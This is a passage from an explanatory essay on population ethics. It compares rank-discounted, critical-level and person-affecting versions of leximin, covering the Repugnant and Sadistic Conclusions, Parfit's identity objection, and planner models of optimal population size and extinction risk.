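where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1, u is an increasing function of welfare, and c is a critical level of at least zero. If u is simply welfare and c is 0, these are the weighted sums used earlier to approximate leximin, except that every term has one extra factor of β, which doesn't affect the ranking.

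If β is 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The outcome (2, 8, 9) scores 1 + 2 + 1.125 = 4.125, (8, 9) scores 6.25 and (9) scores 4.5. Removing A is an improvement, but then removing B is not, so removal stops with two people left.

Adding A at the bottom of the list moves B and C up one place, which halves their combined contribution from 6.25 to 3.125. A contributes half of her own welfare, so she makes up for the loss exactly when her welfare is 6.25. This critical level depends on who else exists. If everyone else is at 9, it is 4.5 with one other person, 6.75 with two, 7.875 with three and about 8.99 with ten. Asheim and Zuber show that the critical level lies between c and the highest existing welfare level whenever someone is above c.

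If u is welfare, c is 0 and everyone within each outcome is equally well off at a level above zero, rank-discounting gives the same ranking as population-adjusted maximin with θ equal to β. The two rules can differ when welfare is unequal. They also differ below zero, where two people at −5 are as good as one under population-adjusted maximin but worse under rank-discounting. Suppose adding A at 2 would also benefit B and C. Under rank-discounting with β at 0.5, the addition is an improvement if B and C both rise above 14. Under population-adjusted maximin, no gain to B and C would be enough, because A's 2 would still be the minimum.

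Rank-discounting avoids the Repugnant Conclusion even if c is 0. With β at 0.5, the weights add up to less than 1 however many people there are, so a population of any size with everyone at 50 scores less than one person at 100, who scores 50. The rule does not generally favor tiny populations. Ten billion people at 8.9 score almost 8.9, while one person at 9 scores 4.5. Asheim and Zuber show that the rule satisfies the negative mere addition principle but violates Mere Addition, because adding a person with low positive welfare reduces the weights of everyone better off.

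That reduction in weights can also lead to the Sadistic Conclusion, which naive leximin and population-adjusted maximin avoid. Suppose one person exists at 100, so the score is 50. Adding someone at −0.1 lowers it to 24.95. Adding five people at 1 instead lowers it to about 2.5, because the person at 100 moves from the first rank to the sixth, so it is better to add the person whose life is not worth living. Asheim and Zuber prove that a weaker condition holds if welfare has an upper limit. Under this condition, there is some number of sufficiently bad lives that is never better to add than any number of good ones.

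### The dilemma that rank-discounting addresses

Asheim and Zuber present rank-discounting as a way out of a dilemma that Fleurbaey and Tungodden described in 2010. A rule that adds up welfare can impose a large loss on the worst-off person to give tiny gains to enough well-off people. Maximin and leximin can impose large losses on any number of people to give a tiny gain to the worst-off person. Fleurbaey and Tungodden call the first result the tyranny of aggregation and the second the tyranny of non-aggregation.

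Two modest requirements have been proposed. Minimal aggregation requires that, in at least one population, a small enough loss to one person be acceptable if everyone else gains enough. Minimal non-aggregation requires that, if a badly-off person gains enough, some small loss to the best-off be acceptable, however many there are.

In the broad class of rules that Asheim and Zuber study, no rule meets both requirements if copying a whole population must leave rankings unchanged. Rank-discounting violates that condition. With β at 0.5, (2, 9) is better than (4, 4), because it scores 3.25 and (4, 4) scores 3. If we double both groups, (4, 4, 4, 4) is better, because it scores 3.75 and (2, 2, 9, 9) scores about 3.19. Doubling a population moves weight towards its worst-off members, and the more copies we make, the closer the ranking comes to leximin.

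To compare populations of different sizes, Asheim and Zuber consider rules that add up everyone's welfare relative to a critical level, with weights that never rise from one rank to the next. Such a rule avoids three unattractive conclusions (the Repugnant Conclusion, the reversed repugnant conclusion and the Very Sadistic Conclusion) if and only if the second-lowest person has some weight and the weights have a finite sum. The Very Sadistic Conclusion, named by Arrhenius, is that for any population with terrible lives, some population with lives worth living is worse.

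The stronger one's objection to leximin, the less of the dilemma this resolves. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that their rules still violate Arrhenius's condition on priority for a single person. Suppose A has 2, a million people have 5 and any number of others have 100. With β at 0.5, raising A to 2.1 outweighs lowering everyone at 100 to 6, because the million people at 5 reduce the combined weight of those at 100 almost to zero. Minimal aggregation requires only that the others' gains can outweigh a loss in some population, so a rule can satisfy it and still rank the outcomes this way.

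They also accept that dropping existence independence makes unaffected people relevant. Evaluating a population policy today would require knowing how well off the dead were and what policies people will adopt in the far future.

### When many other people exist

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, divides each outcome into a background population, which is the same whatever we choose, and a foreground population, which is not. Their theorem about rank-discounting assumes that the background includes welfare levels below, above and between all those in the foreground. If such a background is large enough, rank-discounting agrees with every strict ranking of the foreground populations by critical-level leximin, where the critical level c is the highest welfare level in the background.

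The required size of the background population depends on the comparison, but it can be quite small. In one of their examples, the background is N people at 100, and we can add either two people at 99, or one at 98 and one at 1,000. With β at 0.5, adding the two at 99 is better once N reaches 10, although total welfare is 900 lower.

A background population also removes most of the protection that rank-discounting gave A. If only B and C exist, at 8 and 9, adding A is an improvement as long as she has more than 6.25. But if a million people at 10 also exist, adding her makes things worse unless she has at least 10, even though her life and its effects on others are the same. With enough people at the top level, rank-discounting therefore creates the same incentive as naive leximin to prevent anyone below that level from existing, and again leads to the Snobbish Conclusion.

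One could postpone this result by choosing a β very close to 1. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate that about a hundred billion humans have ever lived. If β is one trillionth less than 1, the weight at the hundred-billionth rank is still about 90 per cent of the weight at the first, so at that population size the rule is close to critical-level utilitarianism. If β is one millionth less than 1, the weights become negligible long before the hundred-billionth rank. Any given β compromises between adding up welfare and leximin only over a certain range of population sizes, and a large enough population always moves the rule towards leximin.

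Tarsney and Thomas show that if the weights instead level off at a positive value, the rule approaches total utilitarianism as the background population grows, as long as nobody in the foreground is worse off than everyone in the background. But these weights have an infinite sum, so by Asheim and Zuber's result the rule implies either the Repugnant Conclusion or the Very Sadistic Conclusion.

Someone might instead leave the dead and other people beyond our influence out of the ranking. Tarsney and Thomas object that people living at different times would then evaluate different populations. Even if they shared a theory and had the same information, their choices could lead to an outcome that each of them considers worse than one they could have reached together. Leaving out the past also might not make the background population small, because most choices have little effect on how many people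 will live at each welfare level in the near future.

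## Person-affecting versions of leximin

Naive leximin ranks (8, 9) above (2, 8, 9) even though nobody is better off when A does not exist. Critical levels and population weights make such rankings rarer, but they still allow one outcome to be better than another without being better for anyone. Person-affecting views rule this out by holding that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

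How much this idea excludes depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. *Narrowly Person-Affecting Axiology* notes that most philosophers of population ethics assume it cannot. If they are wrong and A gains 2 by existing, we should compare (2, 8, 9) with (0, 8, 9), which is critical-level leximin with a critical level of 0. Parfit argues similarly in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* that a person-affecting version of utilitarianism may lead back to ranking by totals unless we assume that conceiving someone cannot benefit them. A person-affecting leximin that differs from critical-level leximin must therefore give no weight to the good lives of people who would otherwise not exist.

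### Whose welfare counts

There are at least three ways to restrict leximin accordingly:

- Shared-people leximin: to compare two outcomes, leave out everyone who exists in only one of them and compare the rest by leximin.
- Necessitarian leximin: leave out everyone who would be missing from at least one available option, and rank all the options by leximin for the people who remain.
- The complaint rule: choose the option that gives rise to the weakest "strongest complaint". People have a complaint against an option if they exist in it and would do better under another one, with never existing counted as 0. People who never exist have no complaint.

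In criticising Peter Singer, Parfit distinguishes the groups that the first two rules count: people who will exist whichever of two things we do, and people who will exist whatever we do. According to Tungodden and Vallentyne's *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size* (2006), M. A. Roberts gives priority to people who exist in both of two alternatives. Greaves names David Heyd as an advocate of necessitarianism and notes that Singer discusses it sympathetically but does not strongly advocate it. These views are usually combined with adding up welfare, but leximin versions are easy to construct.

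The complaint rule is close to Meacham's Harm Minimizing View, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. On this view, an option harms a person by the amount her welfare falls short of the most she could have had, and we should choose the option with the smallest total harm. Meacham says that Roberts's view has almost identical implications. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, looks at the strongest complaint instead of the total, but defends this for choices under risk with a fixed population.

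Rendall (2013), in *Priority and Desert*, credits Michael Otsuka, Alex Voorhoeve and Marc Fleurbaey with a related theory based on competing claims. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, apply their version to people who may never exist. In their example, a couple will have one child, who is equally likely to be a girl or a boy. We can help the couple move to a place where the child will have 60 either way, or to one where a girl would have 40 and a boy 80. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey favour the first. But they consider only choices that leave the number of people unchanged and in which every life is worth living, so their view doesn't settle whether preventing a life is bad. *Equality or priority about competing claims?* (2022) argues that the egalitarian version of the theory fails for people who may never exist.

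Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's critical-level leximin is not person-affecting in this sense. It satisfies anonymity, so it ignores who has which level.

The complaint rule also needs a measure of how strong each complaint is. If we measure complaints by the size of the loss, as Meacham measures harm, the rule departs from leximin even in a fixed group. In (2, 8, 9), A has 1 less than she could have had, while in (3, 4, 5), B and C each have 4 less, so the rule favours (2, 8, 9). To preserve leximin's priority for the worst-off, we can instead count a complaint as stronger the lower the complainant's welfare. A's complaint at 2 is then stronger than B's at 4, so the rule favours (3, 4, 5). For two options with the same people, this measure agrees with leximin unless the strongest complaints tie. We use this measure here except where stated.

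### Killing, preventing and the asymmetry

If welfare is counted over a whole lifetime, Dora exists whether or not someone kills her, and her welfare is 20 if she is killed and 35 if not. All three rules therefore rank killing her as worse. They also reject using the ruler's weapon, which would prevent a future life at 10 but leave the worst-off person now alive with 20 instead of 35. The person at 10 would have no complaint about existing, because that life is worth living.

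The rules also do not favour killing people to replace them with others who would be better off, since the victims lose and their replacements would have no complaint if they never existed. *Repugnance and replacement* notes that many person-affecting views would in principle endorse replacing people against their will, and lists narrow necessitarian views among the exceptions.

Preventing lives is a different matter. The table assumes that there are two options and that everyone else is equally well off under both.

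| Change | Shared-people leximin | Necessitarian leximin | Complaint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing Dora | worse | worse | worse |
| Preventing a life at 2 | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| Preventing a life at −3 | neutral | neutral | better |
| Preventing a billion lives at 80 | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| Preventing a billion lives at 80 and one at −3 | neutral | neutral | better |

None of these rules favours preventing A's life at 2, so in this case they all remove the incentive naive leximin creates. But shared-people and necessitarian leximin are also neutral about creating someone at −3, and they count creating that person as an improvement if it would make B better off by 0.1.

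Many people think we have a reason not to create miserable people but no corresponding reason to create happy ones, a view philosophers call the asymmetry. The complaint rule explains this by applying the same principle to both. Someone who exists at −3 has a complaint, because never existing would have been better for her. Someone at 80 has no complaint if she exists, because 80 is better than 0, and if she doesn't exist, there is nobody to complain.

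The same reasoning has a troubling consequence for groups. In one of Meacham's examples, we can create either nobody or two people, one at 5 and one at −5. His view requires creating nobody, because the person at −5 suffers a harm of 5 that the other person's good life does not offset, and even a billion people at 80 would not offset it. The complaint rule therefore favours having no next generation if even one member would be miserable, just as critical-level leximin does when the critical level is 0. Adding up complaints instead of considering only the strongest gives the same result here, because the happy people have no complaints.

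How we measure complaints matters if the present generation has something to lose. Suppose two living people will have 60 and 70 if there is a next generation, and 55 and 65 if there is not. If one member of the next generation would have −3, the complaint rule favours childlessness, because −3 is lower than 55. Measuring complaints by loss instead favours having children, because a loss of 5 is greater than a loss of 3. The weapon case is more disturbing. If the future person would have −3 instead of 10, the complaint rule favours using the weapon, because −3 is lower than the 20 that the worst-off victim would have. The victims' complaints are much stronger when measured by loss, so this measure protects the living better, but it gives up leximin.

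The complaint rule can oppose creating a generation even if every life in it would be worth living. Meacham describes a choice between three futures, leaving aside people who already exist. Three people could have welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3, the same three could all have 2, or nobody could exist. Someone has a complaint in each of the first two futures, because the person at 1 could have had 2, and one of the people at 2 could have had 3. Only the empty future has no complaints, so the rule requires it.

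Neutrality about good lives can also be hard to accept. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, imagines that the Earth will vaporise next year, killing everyone painlessly. We can prevent this and secure a thousand more generations, most of them with good lives, but only if everyone now alive endures suffering slightly worse for them than a painless death. If we have no reason to ensure that future generations exist, we should accept annihilation. All three leximin rules imply the same, because annihilation is slightly better for everyone alive and the rules do not count people who would never exist. Unlike naive leximin, the rules do not treat the absence of these generations as a gain in itself, but any gain to the living, however small, is enough to justify it.

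### A cycle of improvements

Shared-people leximin can rank outcomes in a circle. Three people, p, q and r, could exist in these combinations:

- X: p has 5 and q has 1.
- Y: q has 2 and r has 1.
- Z: r has 2 and p has 4.

Only q exists in both X and Y, and q is better off in Y, so Y is better than X. Only r exists in both Y and Z, and r is better off in Z, so Z is better than Y. Only p exists in both Z and X, and p is better off in X, so X is better than Z. Whichever outcome we choose, another one is better. Ordinary leximin avoids this problem by comparing the lists (1, 5), (1, 2) and (2, 4) for X, Y and Z, which ranks Z first, X second and Y third.

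Leximin's extreme priority for the worst-off is not what causes the cycle. Sakamoto (2025), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, shows that a seemingly harmless principle is enough. On this principle, an outcome is better if everyone except one person prefers it and that person does not prefer the alternative. Two people, a and b, are enough to illustrate the problem if we assume that nobody prefers existing to not existing, or the reverse:

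1. a does not exist and b has 2.
2. a has 1 and b has 3.
3. a has 2 and b does not exist.
4. a has 3 and b has 1.

Each outcome is better than the one before it, because one person gains and the other is missing from one of the two outcomes. But the first is better than the fourth, since b has 2 instead of 1. We can build a similar cycle for a hundred people with two hundred outcomes, in which 99 people gain at every step.

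Rules that consider all the available options together avoid such cycles. If X, Y and Z are all available, necessitarian leximin ranks them as equally good, because nobody exists in all three. The complaint rule chooses Z, where only p, at 4, has a complaint, while in both X and Y someone at 1 has a complaint. If Y is not available, the complaint rule chooses X instead, because q then exists only in X and has no complaint, but p would still have one in Z.

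So whether we should choose X or Z depends on whether we could also have chosen Y. Greaves says this kind of dependence is arguably a deep problem, but notes that Meacham and the philosopher Larry Temkin have defended similar features as possible virtues. The dependence seems reasonable for q, who has a complaint only if Y was possible. It is much less reasonable under necessitarian leximin, where adding an option can remove people from consideration.

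One of Parfit's cases shows why. A woman plans to conceive in a few months and can take a treatment now that would prevent her child from having a disability, without changing which child she has. Suppose the child's welfare would be 50 with the treatment and 20 without it, and the treatment would lower the woman's own welfare from 60 to 59.9. Shared-people leximin favours the treatment, because the child exists with or without it and 50 is higher than 20. But the woman could remain childless, so the child does not exist in every outcome open to her. Necessitarian leximin therefore gives the child's welfare no weight and favours refusing the treatment.

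### Parfit's identity objection

Parfit's main objection to person-affecting principles is that our choices affect which people will exist. In another of his cases, a woman has an illness that would give any child she conceives now a disability, though the child's life would still be worth living. If she waits two months, she will have a different, healthy child. Conceiving now is therefore not worse for the child she would have, and it is not worse under any of the three rules.

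The objection is more serious for policies with long-term effects. Parfit compares a Short Term Policy, which slightly raises the quality of life for the next few generations but greatly lowers it later, with a Long Term Policy that avoids the decline. The choice of policy affects whom people marry and when they have children, so eventually different people will exist under each. Suppose two people alive today would have 61 and 71 under the Short Term Policy and 60 and 70 under the Long Term Policy. Two later people would each have 5 under the Short Term Policy, and two different people would each have 80 under the Long Term Policy. All three rules favour the Short Term Policy, because it is better for the two people who exist either way and nobody at 5 could have had more. Ordinary leximin favours the Long Term Policy, because its lowest level is 60 instead of 5. Parfit finds the reasoning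 even more disturbing than the conclusion, since a person-affecting principle gives the decline no weight.

The conflict with ordinary leximin can arise even in very small groups. In an example from Tungodden and Vallentyne with three possible people, option A gives the second person 3 and the third person 1, while option B gives the first and second people 2 each. Ordinary leximin prefers B because its minimum is higher. But only the second person exists in both options, and this person is better off in A, so all three person-affecting rules choose A despite its lower minimum.

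One reply is that person-affecting principles cover only part of morality. Tungodden and Vallentyne limit their theory to justice, understood as what we owe to particular people, and leave open whether some choices are wrong without wronging anyone. Rüger combines people's complaints with an impersonal ranking of outcomes. He rejects the view that creating good lives is neutral, but holds that we have stronger reasons to prevent miserable lives than to create good ones. Views of this kind can condemn the Short Term Policy, but they need an impersonal ranking of groups of different sizes. If that ranking is naive leximin, it brings back the incentive to prevent good lives.

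Parfit also considers letting "the resulting people" refer to whoever exists under each policy. The woman should then wait, because her child, whoever that is, will be better off. He thinks this "seems a cheat", but it gives good advice as long as the number of people is the same. For different numbers, Singer proposed comparing only a core group. If the smaller population has P members, we compare them with the best-off P members of the larger one. Parfit shows that this also leads to a cycle, which one can illustrate with three populations:

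- (7, 9) is worse than (2, 2, 9, 9), whose best-off two people have (9, 9).
- (2, 2, 9, 9) is worse than (1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 6, 6, 6), whose best-off four people have (6, 6, 6, 6).
- (1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 6, 6, 6) is worse than (7, 9), because its best-off two people have only (6, 6).

This holds whether we compare the core groups by leximin or, as Singer does, by average welfare. Singer suggests that we should not expect transitivity when each comparison covers different people. Parfit accepts this explanation but insists that a moral principle must not yield intransitive judgements.

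Singer's other proposal fixes the size of the core at the smallest population that any feasible policy would produce. This prevents a cycle within a single choice, but the core grows when the population does. Under this principle, people who start at (7, 9) should move to (2, 2, 9, 9), and the next generation, whose core has four people, should move to (1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 6, 6, 6). If every generation follows the principle, the population keeps growing and life keeps getting worse. Parfit adds that if having no children is feasible, the core is empty and the principle provides no guidance.

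Meacham's reply relies on counterpart theory. On this theory, what could have happened to a person depends on what happens to her counterpart, someone suitably similar to her, in another possible outcome. Meacham discusses Parfit's case of a 14-year-old girl who could have a child now, with welfare 5, or a different child later, with welfare 10. If we treat the two possible children as counterparts, having a child now causes a harm of 5, so the girl should wait. Meacham proposes counterpart relations that pair as many people as possible across outcomes, even if we would ordinarily regard them as different people.

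Pairing people solves the problem when the populations are the same size, but when they differ, the result depends on who is left unpaired. Suppose one policy would lead to a future generation at (8, 9) and another to a different generation at (2, 8, 9). If we pair people with equal welfare, the person at 2 is left unpaired and nobody has a complaint. If we instead pair the person at 2 with the one at 8, the person at 2 has a strong complaint, and the rule favours the smaller generation. Pairing can also create more complaints, because future people who could not otherwise have been better off now have better-off counterparts. A critic raised this worry about Meacham's view, on which creating happy people would almost never be acceptable. Meacham responded with his case of the three futures, which shows that the problem can also arise without counterparts.

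Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues against every view on which we may create people with good lives but don't have to. Narrow views, which allow creating a worse-off child instead of a different, better-off one, have implausible implications in a case he calls Expanded Non-Identity. Wide views, which forbid this, face problems in another case, Two-Shot Non-Identity. If Thornley is right, no way of matching people across outcomes will solve all of the complaint rule's problems.

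### Leaving groups of different sizes unranked

A more cautious approach is to apply leximin to groups of equal size and leave all other comparisons open. In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, Sakamoto derives this rule from four axioms. The first two are anonymity and strong Pareto. The third, replication invariance, requires that copying two groups the same number of times leave their ranking unchanged. The fourth, strong non-aggregation, requires that for any gain to one person there be some smaller loss that any number of better-off people should accept, provided they remain better off. The proof copies the groups and lets small losses accumulate, much like Zuber's argument for maximin.

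Sakamoto applies replication invariance only to groups of equal size. This condition implies that if (3, 4) is better than (2, 9), then (3, 3, 4, 4) is better than (2, 2, 9, 9). Relative leximin assumes that (3, 4) is as good as (3, 3, 4, 4), but Sakamoto's condition does not imply this, so groups of different sizes can remain unranked.

If we extend anonymity to different people, equal-size leximin avoids much of the identity objection. The woman with the illness should wait, because the same number of people will exist either way and the lowest level is higher if she waits. The Long Term Policy is also better if the two policies lead to the same number of people. Greaves attributes a view of this kind to Ralf Bader, who treats outcomes as incomparable when they contain different numbers of people. She attributes to Heyd a more radical version, on which outcomes are comparable only if they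 contain the same people.

But equal-size leximin leaves too many obvious comparisons open, because it treats outcomes with different numbers of people as incomparable. Greaves gives the example of an extra person whose existence would turn everyone else's life from bliss to hell. Equal-size leximin would not rank this outcome below the original. It also gives less protection against killing than the person-affecting rules. If Dora would otherwise have had a child at level 80, killing her changes the outcome from (35, 60, 70, 80) to (20, 60, 70), and the rule leaves the two unranked. It also gives no grounds for condemning the ruler's weapon if anyone would have been born later. A lifetime count keeps Dora on the list, but this doesn't help when the lists have different lengths, because the rule doesn't compare them.

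When two options are unranked, a further principle is needed to determine what an agent may do. The simplest such principle permits any option that is not worse than another available option. Suppose a couple at welfare levels 8 and 9 can have no child, a child at 2 or a child at 7. They may have no child or a child at 7, but not a child at 2, because (7, 8, 9) is better than (2, 8, 9).

If the choices come in sequence, this principle is not enough. The couple might first choose between having a child at 7 and waiting, and later between having no child and having a child at 2. If they judge each choice only by the options still open, they may wait and then have the child at 2, even though they could have had (7, 8, 9). To avoid this, they have to remember the options they have turned down and refuse any outcome that is worse than one of them.

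*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) describes another difficulty, which arises under uncertainty. Suppose there are two gambles on a fair coin, each involving the same two possible people. In the first, one of them will exist, with welfare 2.1. In the second, either both will exist with welfare 2 or neither will exist. Each person has a 50 per cent chance of existing in both gambles and would have slightly higher welfare in the first, so the first seems better for each of them. But equal-size leximin doesn't compare one extra person with two or with none, so it ranks no result of the first gamble above any result of the second. The paper assumes that a gamble cannot be better in that case. A defender of the rule could reply that a chance of existing isn't good for anyone, but this is less convincing here because each person's chance of existing is the same in both gambles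 and only their welfare if they exist differs.

An agent could also use a second ranking for the comparisons that leximin leaves open. In *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) characterise incomplete rankings that compare some groups of different sizes, but these rankings compare groups of the same size by generalised utilitarianism rather than leximin. The leximin version of a critical range would fill some of the gaps, because it fails to rank the addition of a person who affects nobody else only if that person's welfare falls within the range.

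## How many people a minimum-welfare planner would choose

In most of the examples so far, an extra person left everyone else's welfare unchanged. Economic models of population instead assume that people share a limited resource, so each extra person leaves less for the others. A planner then chooses the population size.

*Rationalizable solutions to pure population problems* (Bossert, Donaldson and Blackorby, 1999) studies the simplest case, in which the planner divides a single resource equally and decides how many people will share it. Suppose there are 10 units, and someone who consumes c units has a welfare of 1 − 1/c, so a person who consumes 1 is at the neutral level. If we set aside the empty population, maximin and average utilitarianism both choose one person, who consumes all 10 units. Total utilitarianism chooses five people who consume 2 each. Critical-level leximin with a critical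 level of zero chooses nine people who consume 1.11 each, because a tenth person would bring everyone down to neutral.

Zuber points out that utilitarians and egalitarians who agree about population size would make the same choice in this case, since both would share the resource equally. He therefore uses a model with two generations, in which it can be worth giving one generation more than the other.

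### Zuber's two-generation model

The first generation has a fixed number of members, and the resource would let each of them consume w if they used it all up. The planner chooses r, the number of children per member of the first generation, and what each generation consumes. Any resource the first generation leaves is worth more to the second, because the resource regrows and technology improves. Each unit saved gives the children 1 + g units, where g is productivity growth from both causes. If parents consume c and children consume d, the constraint is

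c + r × d/(1 + g) ≤ w.

For a given r, a maximin planner makes everyone's consumption equal. Setting c = d, each person gets

w(1 + g)/(1 + g + r).

With w = 10 and g = 1, this is 10 if there are no children, 6.7 with one child per person and 5 with two. The minimum falls as r rises, so a maximin planner who makes no adjustment for population size chooses no next generation. Naive leximin gives the same result. Faster growth doesn't change this, because even if each unit saved gave the children 1,000 units, having one child per person would lower everyone's consumption from 10 to 9.99.

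The person-affecting versions of leximin also favour childlessness, because parents in the model give something up to have children and get nothing in return. So this result doesn't come only from the way naive leximin treats absent people.

Average utilitarianism sometimes chooses growth. The condition depends on ε, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Zuber sets welfare at (c^(1−ε) − 1)/(1 − ε), which is 1 − 1/c when ε is 2. He shows that an average utilitarian planner chooses to have children exactly when

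ln(1 + g) > (ε/(ε − 1)) × ln ε.

When ε is 2, this requires 1 + g to be greater than 4. For example, with w = 10 and 1 + g = 9, average welfare is highest with one child per person. Parents then consume 7.5 and children 22.5, and average welfare rises from 0.9 to 0.911. Under maximin, having no children is better, because the parents would then consume 10. If g is 1, having no children is also best under average utilitarianism.

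Perhaps few people would judge a population by its average welfare alone. Zuber cites a 2017 questionnaire study by Spears in which many respondents thought population size mattered too.

### Weighting the minimum by population size

Zuber applies population-adjusted maximin to this model by multiplying a positive minimum welfare level by nᶿ, where n is the number of people. When θ is 0, this is unadjusted maximin, and when θ is 1, the weight equals the population size. He applies the same weights to average welfare to get a family of utilitarian rules that runs from average utilitarianism, when θ is 0, to total utilitarianism, when θ is 1.

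Whether the planner wants children now depends on how rich the first generation is. If ε is greater than 1, the egalitarian planner chooses to have children when

w > (1 + (ε − 1)/(θ(1 + g)))^(1/(ε − 1)).

With ε = 2 and g = 1, the egalitarian threshold is 1 + 1/(2θ). For θ = 0.5, this is 2, or twice the neutral level of consumption. For θ = 0.1, it is 6, and it rises without limit as θ approaches zero. The utilitarian thresholds are lower, at 1.83 and 5.14. Zuber proves that if ln(1 + g) is at most 1, the utilitarian threshold is never higher than the egalitarian one, so at low levels of resources the utilitarian planner never chooses a smaller population than the egalitarian planner.

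This doesn't hold for richer societies. Zuber calculates the optimum for ε = 1.1, g = 1 and several values of w. When w is 50 or 100 and θ is between about 0.2 and 0.8, the egalitarian planner chooses slightly more children than the utilitarian one. With w = 50 and θ = 0.5, solving the model gives about 15.7 children per person for the egalitarian planner and 15.6 for the utilitarian. The planners differ mainly in how they divide resources. The egalitarian planner gives everyone 5.6, while the utilitarian gives parents 3.2 and children 6.

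In this model, the weight on population size matters far more than the choice between maximin and utilitarianism. Zuber also proves that a higher weight θ never leads to a smaller chosen population, whatever resources are available and however the planner ranks populations of equal size, provided some feasible option is good enough. One special case is the economist Francis Edgeworth's conjecture that total utilitarianism would call for more people than average utilitarianism.

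With w = 100 and θ = 1, the egalitarian optimum is about 76 children per person, because the model puts no limit on births and assumes that children use no resources beyond what they consume. These assumptions make the numbers unsuitable as advice about family size. The weights nᶿ also grow without limit for any θ above zero, so by Zuber's theorem the rule implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

Bounded weights avoid that conclusion, but with them the planner again chooses no children once there are more than a few parents. With weights of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, and with w = 10, g = 1 and ε = 2, a single parent should have three children, and five parents should have one child between them. Six or more parents should have none, because the weight is so close to 2 that another person raises it too little to make up for the lower minimum. A planner for a real society would therefore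 choose no children, as under unadjusted maximin.

### What critical-level leximin chooses

Zuber doesn't derive the optimum for critical-level leximin in this model, but doing so is easy. Let k be the consumption that gives a person the critical level of welfare, and suppose w is above k, so that the first generation could live above that level.

Critical-level leximin ranks a population above any smaller one if everyone in it is above the critical level, and ranks a population with anyone below that level as worse than the first generation alone. Adding a child exactly at the critical level makes no difference in itself, but the child uses resources that would make others better off.

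The planner therefore chooses the largest population in which everyone is above the critical level. With N parents, this is the largest whole number of children below

N(1 + g)(w/k − 1).

There is a best choice only if the number of children must be a whole number. If r could take any value, the planner could always get a little closer to the limit, but nobody would be above the critical level at the limit.

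With one parent, w = 10, g = 1 and the critical level at neutral, the limit is 18, so the planner chooses 17 children and everyone consumes 1.05. With a billion parents, the limit is 18 billion, so the planner chooses one child fewer than that, and everyone's consumption exceeds the neutral level by less than a billionth. With the same resources, naive leximin chooses no children, and therefore extinction, because it in effect sets the critical level at infinity instead of at a low finite level.

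The table compares the rules for one parent, with w = 10, g = 1 and ε = 2.

| Rule | Children | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Naive leximin | 0 | 10 |
| Average utilitarianism | 0 | 10 |
| Critical-level leximin, k = 5 | 1 | 6.67 each |
| Population-adjusted maximin, weights approaching 2 | 3 | 4 each |
| Population-adjusted maximin, weight √n | 5 | 2.86 each |
| Total utilitarianism | 9 | 1.36 for the parent, 1.92 for each child |
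| Critical-level leximin, k = 1 | 17 | 1.05 each |

With a higher critical level, the planner chooses fewer children but still uses almost all extra resources to add people. If w doubles to 20 and k is 5, the planner chooses five children instead of one, and everyone consumes 5.7 rather than 6.67, so people are worse off in the richer society. A total utilitarian planner also uses extra resources to add people, but stops at a consumption level that depends on how much each person gains from consuming more. A critical-level leximin planner ignores the size of these gains and stops only when one more child would leave someone at or below the critical level.

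### When parents care about their children

In Zuber's model, parents gain no welfare from having children. Spiegel (1993), in *Rawlsian optimal population size*, assumes instead that a parent's welfare depends on their own consumption, how many children they have and how well off each child is. One parent consumes part of a fixed stock of resources and leaves an equal bequest to each child. Spiegel compares what the parent would freely choose with what a maximin planner would choose.

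If the children would be at least as well off as the parent, a maximin planner and the parent would make the same choice. The parent is then the worst-off person, so doing what is best for the parent also maximises the minimum. In an economy where each generation is better off than the last, a maximin planner would therefore leave decisions about children to the parents.

If the children would be worse off than the parent, the parent has too many children and leaves each too little. The planner wants larger bequests, which make each child more expensive for the parent. Under Spiegel's assumptions about what parents want, the parent responds by having fewer children. One assumption is that parents care less about each extra child's welfare the more children they have.

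Spiegel also asks how a government could bring this about without dictating family size. Subsidising everything that parents leave to their children would raise bequests but also encourage larger families, so the government would have to combine the subsidy with a tax on each child. Alternatively, it could subsidise consumption per child, for example through education and health care. The formulas for these taxes and subsidies don't directly include how much the parent cares about the children's welfare, which Spiegel finds counterintuitive.

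The planner in this model adds children because they make the parent better off, so the result depends on how much better off. Suppose that with two children, the parent would have a welfare of 50 and each child 30, while with one child, the parent would have 45 and the child 42. The parent prefers two children, but the maximin choice is one. If the parent would have 40 without children, one child is still the maximin choice. If the parent would have 44, the maximin choice is no children, even though having one would make the parent better off and the child would have a good life. Spiegel's comparison doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the best allocation includes some children.

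Spiegel counts only people who exist. If unborn people counted as the worst-off group, he argues, maximin would require us to create them until the world was full of people living barely above starvation. Counting the unborn as worst off is the opposite of how naive leximin treats absent people, and it leads to crowding for the same reason that a low critical level does.

### Climate policy and the risk of extinction

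In several studies, Méjean, Pottier, Zuber and Fleurbaey examine a more realistic choice, in which cutting emissions reduces people's consumption but makes it more likely that later generations will exist. They use a form of utilitarianism rather than leximin, with one adjustable parameter for aversion to inequality and another for the value of a larger population.

*Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) assumes that humanity has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of going extinct each year, and that each degree of warming beyond 1°C adds between one in ten million and one in a hundred to that chance. A climate and economic model calculates consumption and risk under three policies: continuing past trends in emissions, limiting warming to 3°C and limiting it to 2°C. The score for each possible history is average welfare multiplied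 by Nᵝ, where N is the number of people who ever live. A β of 0 gives average utilitarianism and a β of 1 gives total utilitarianism. Inequality aversion, η, plays the same role as ε in Zuber's model and ranges from 0.5 to 5.

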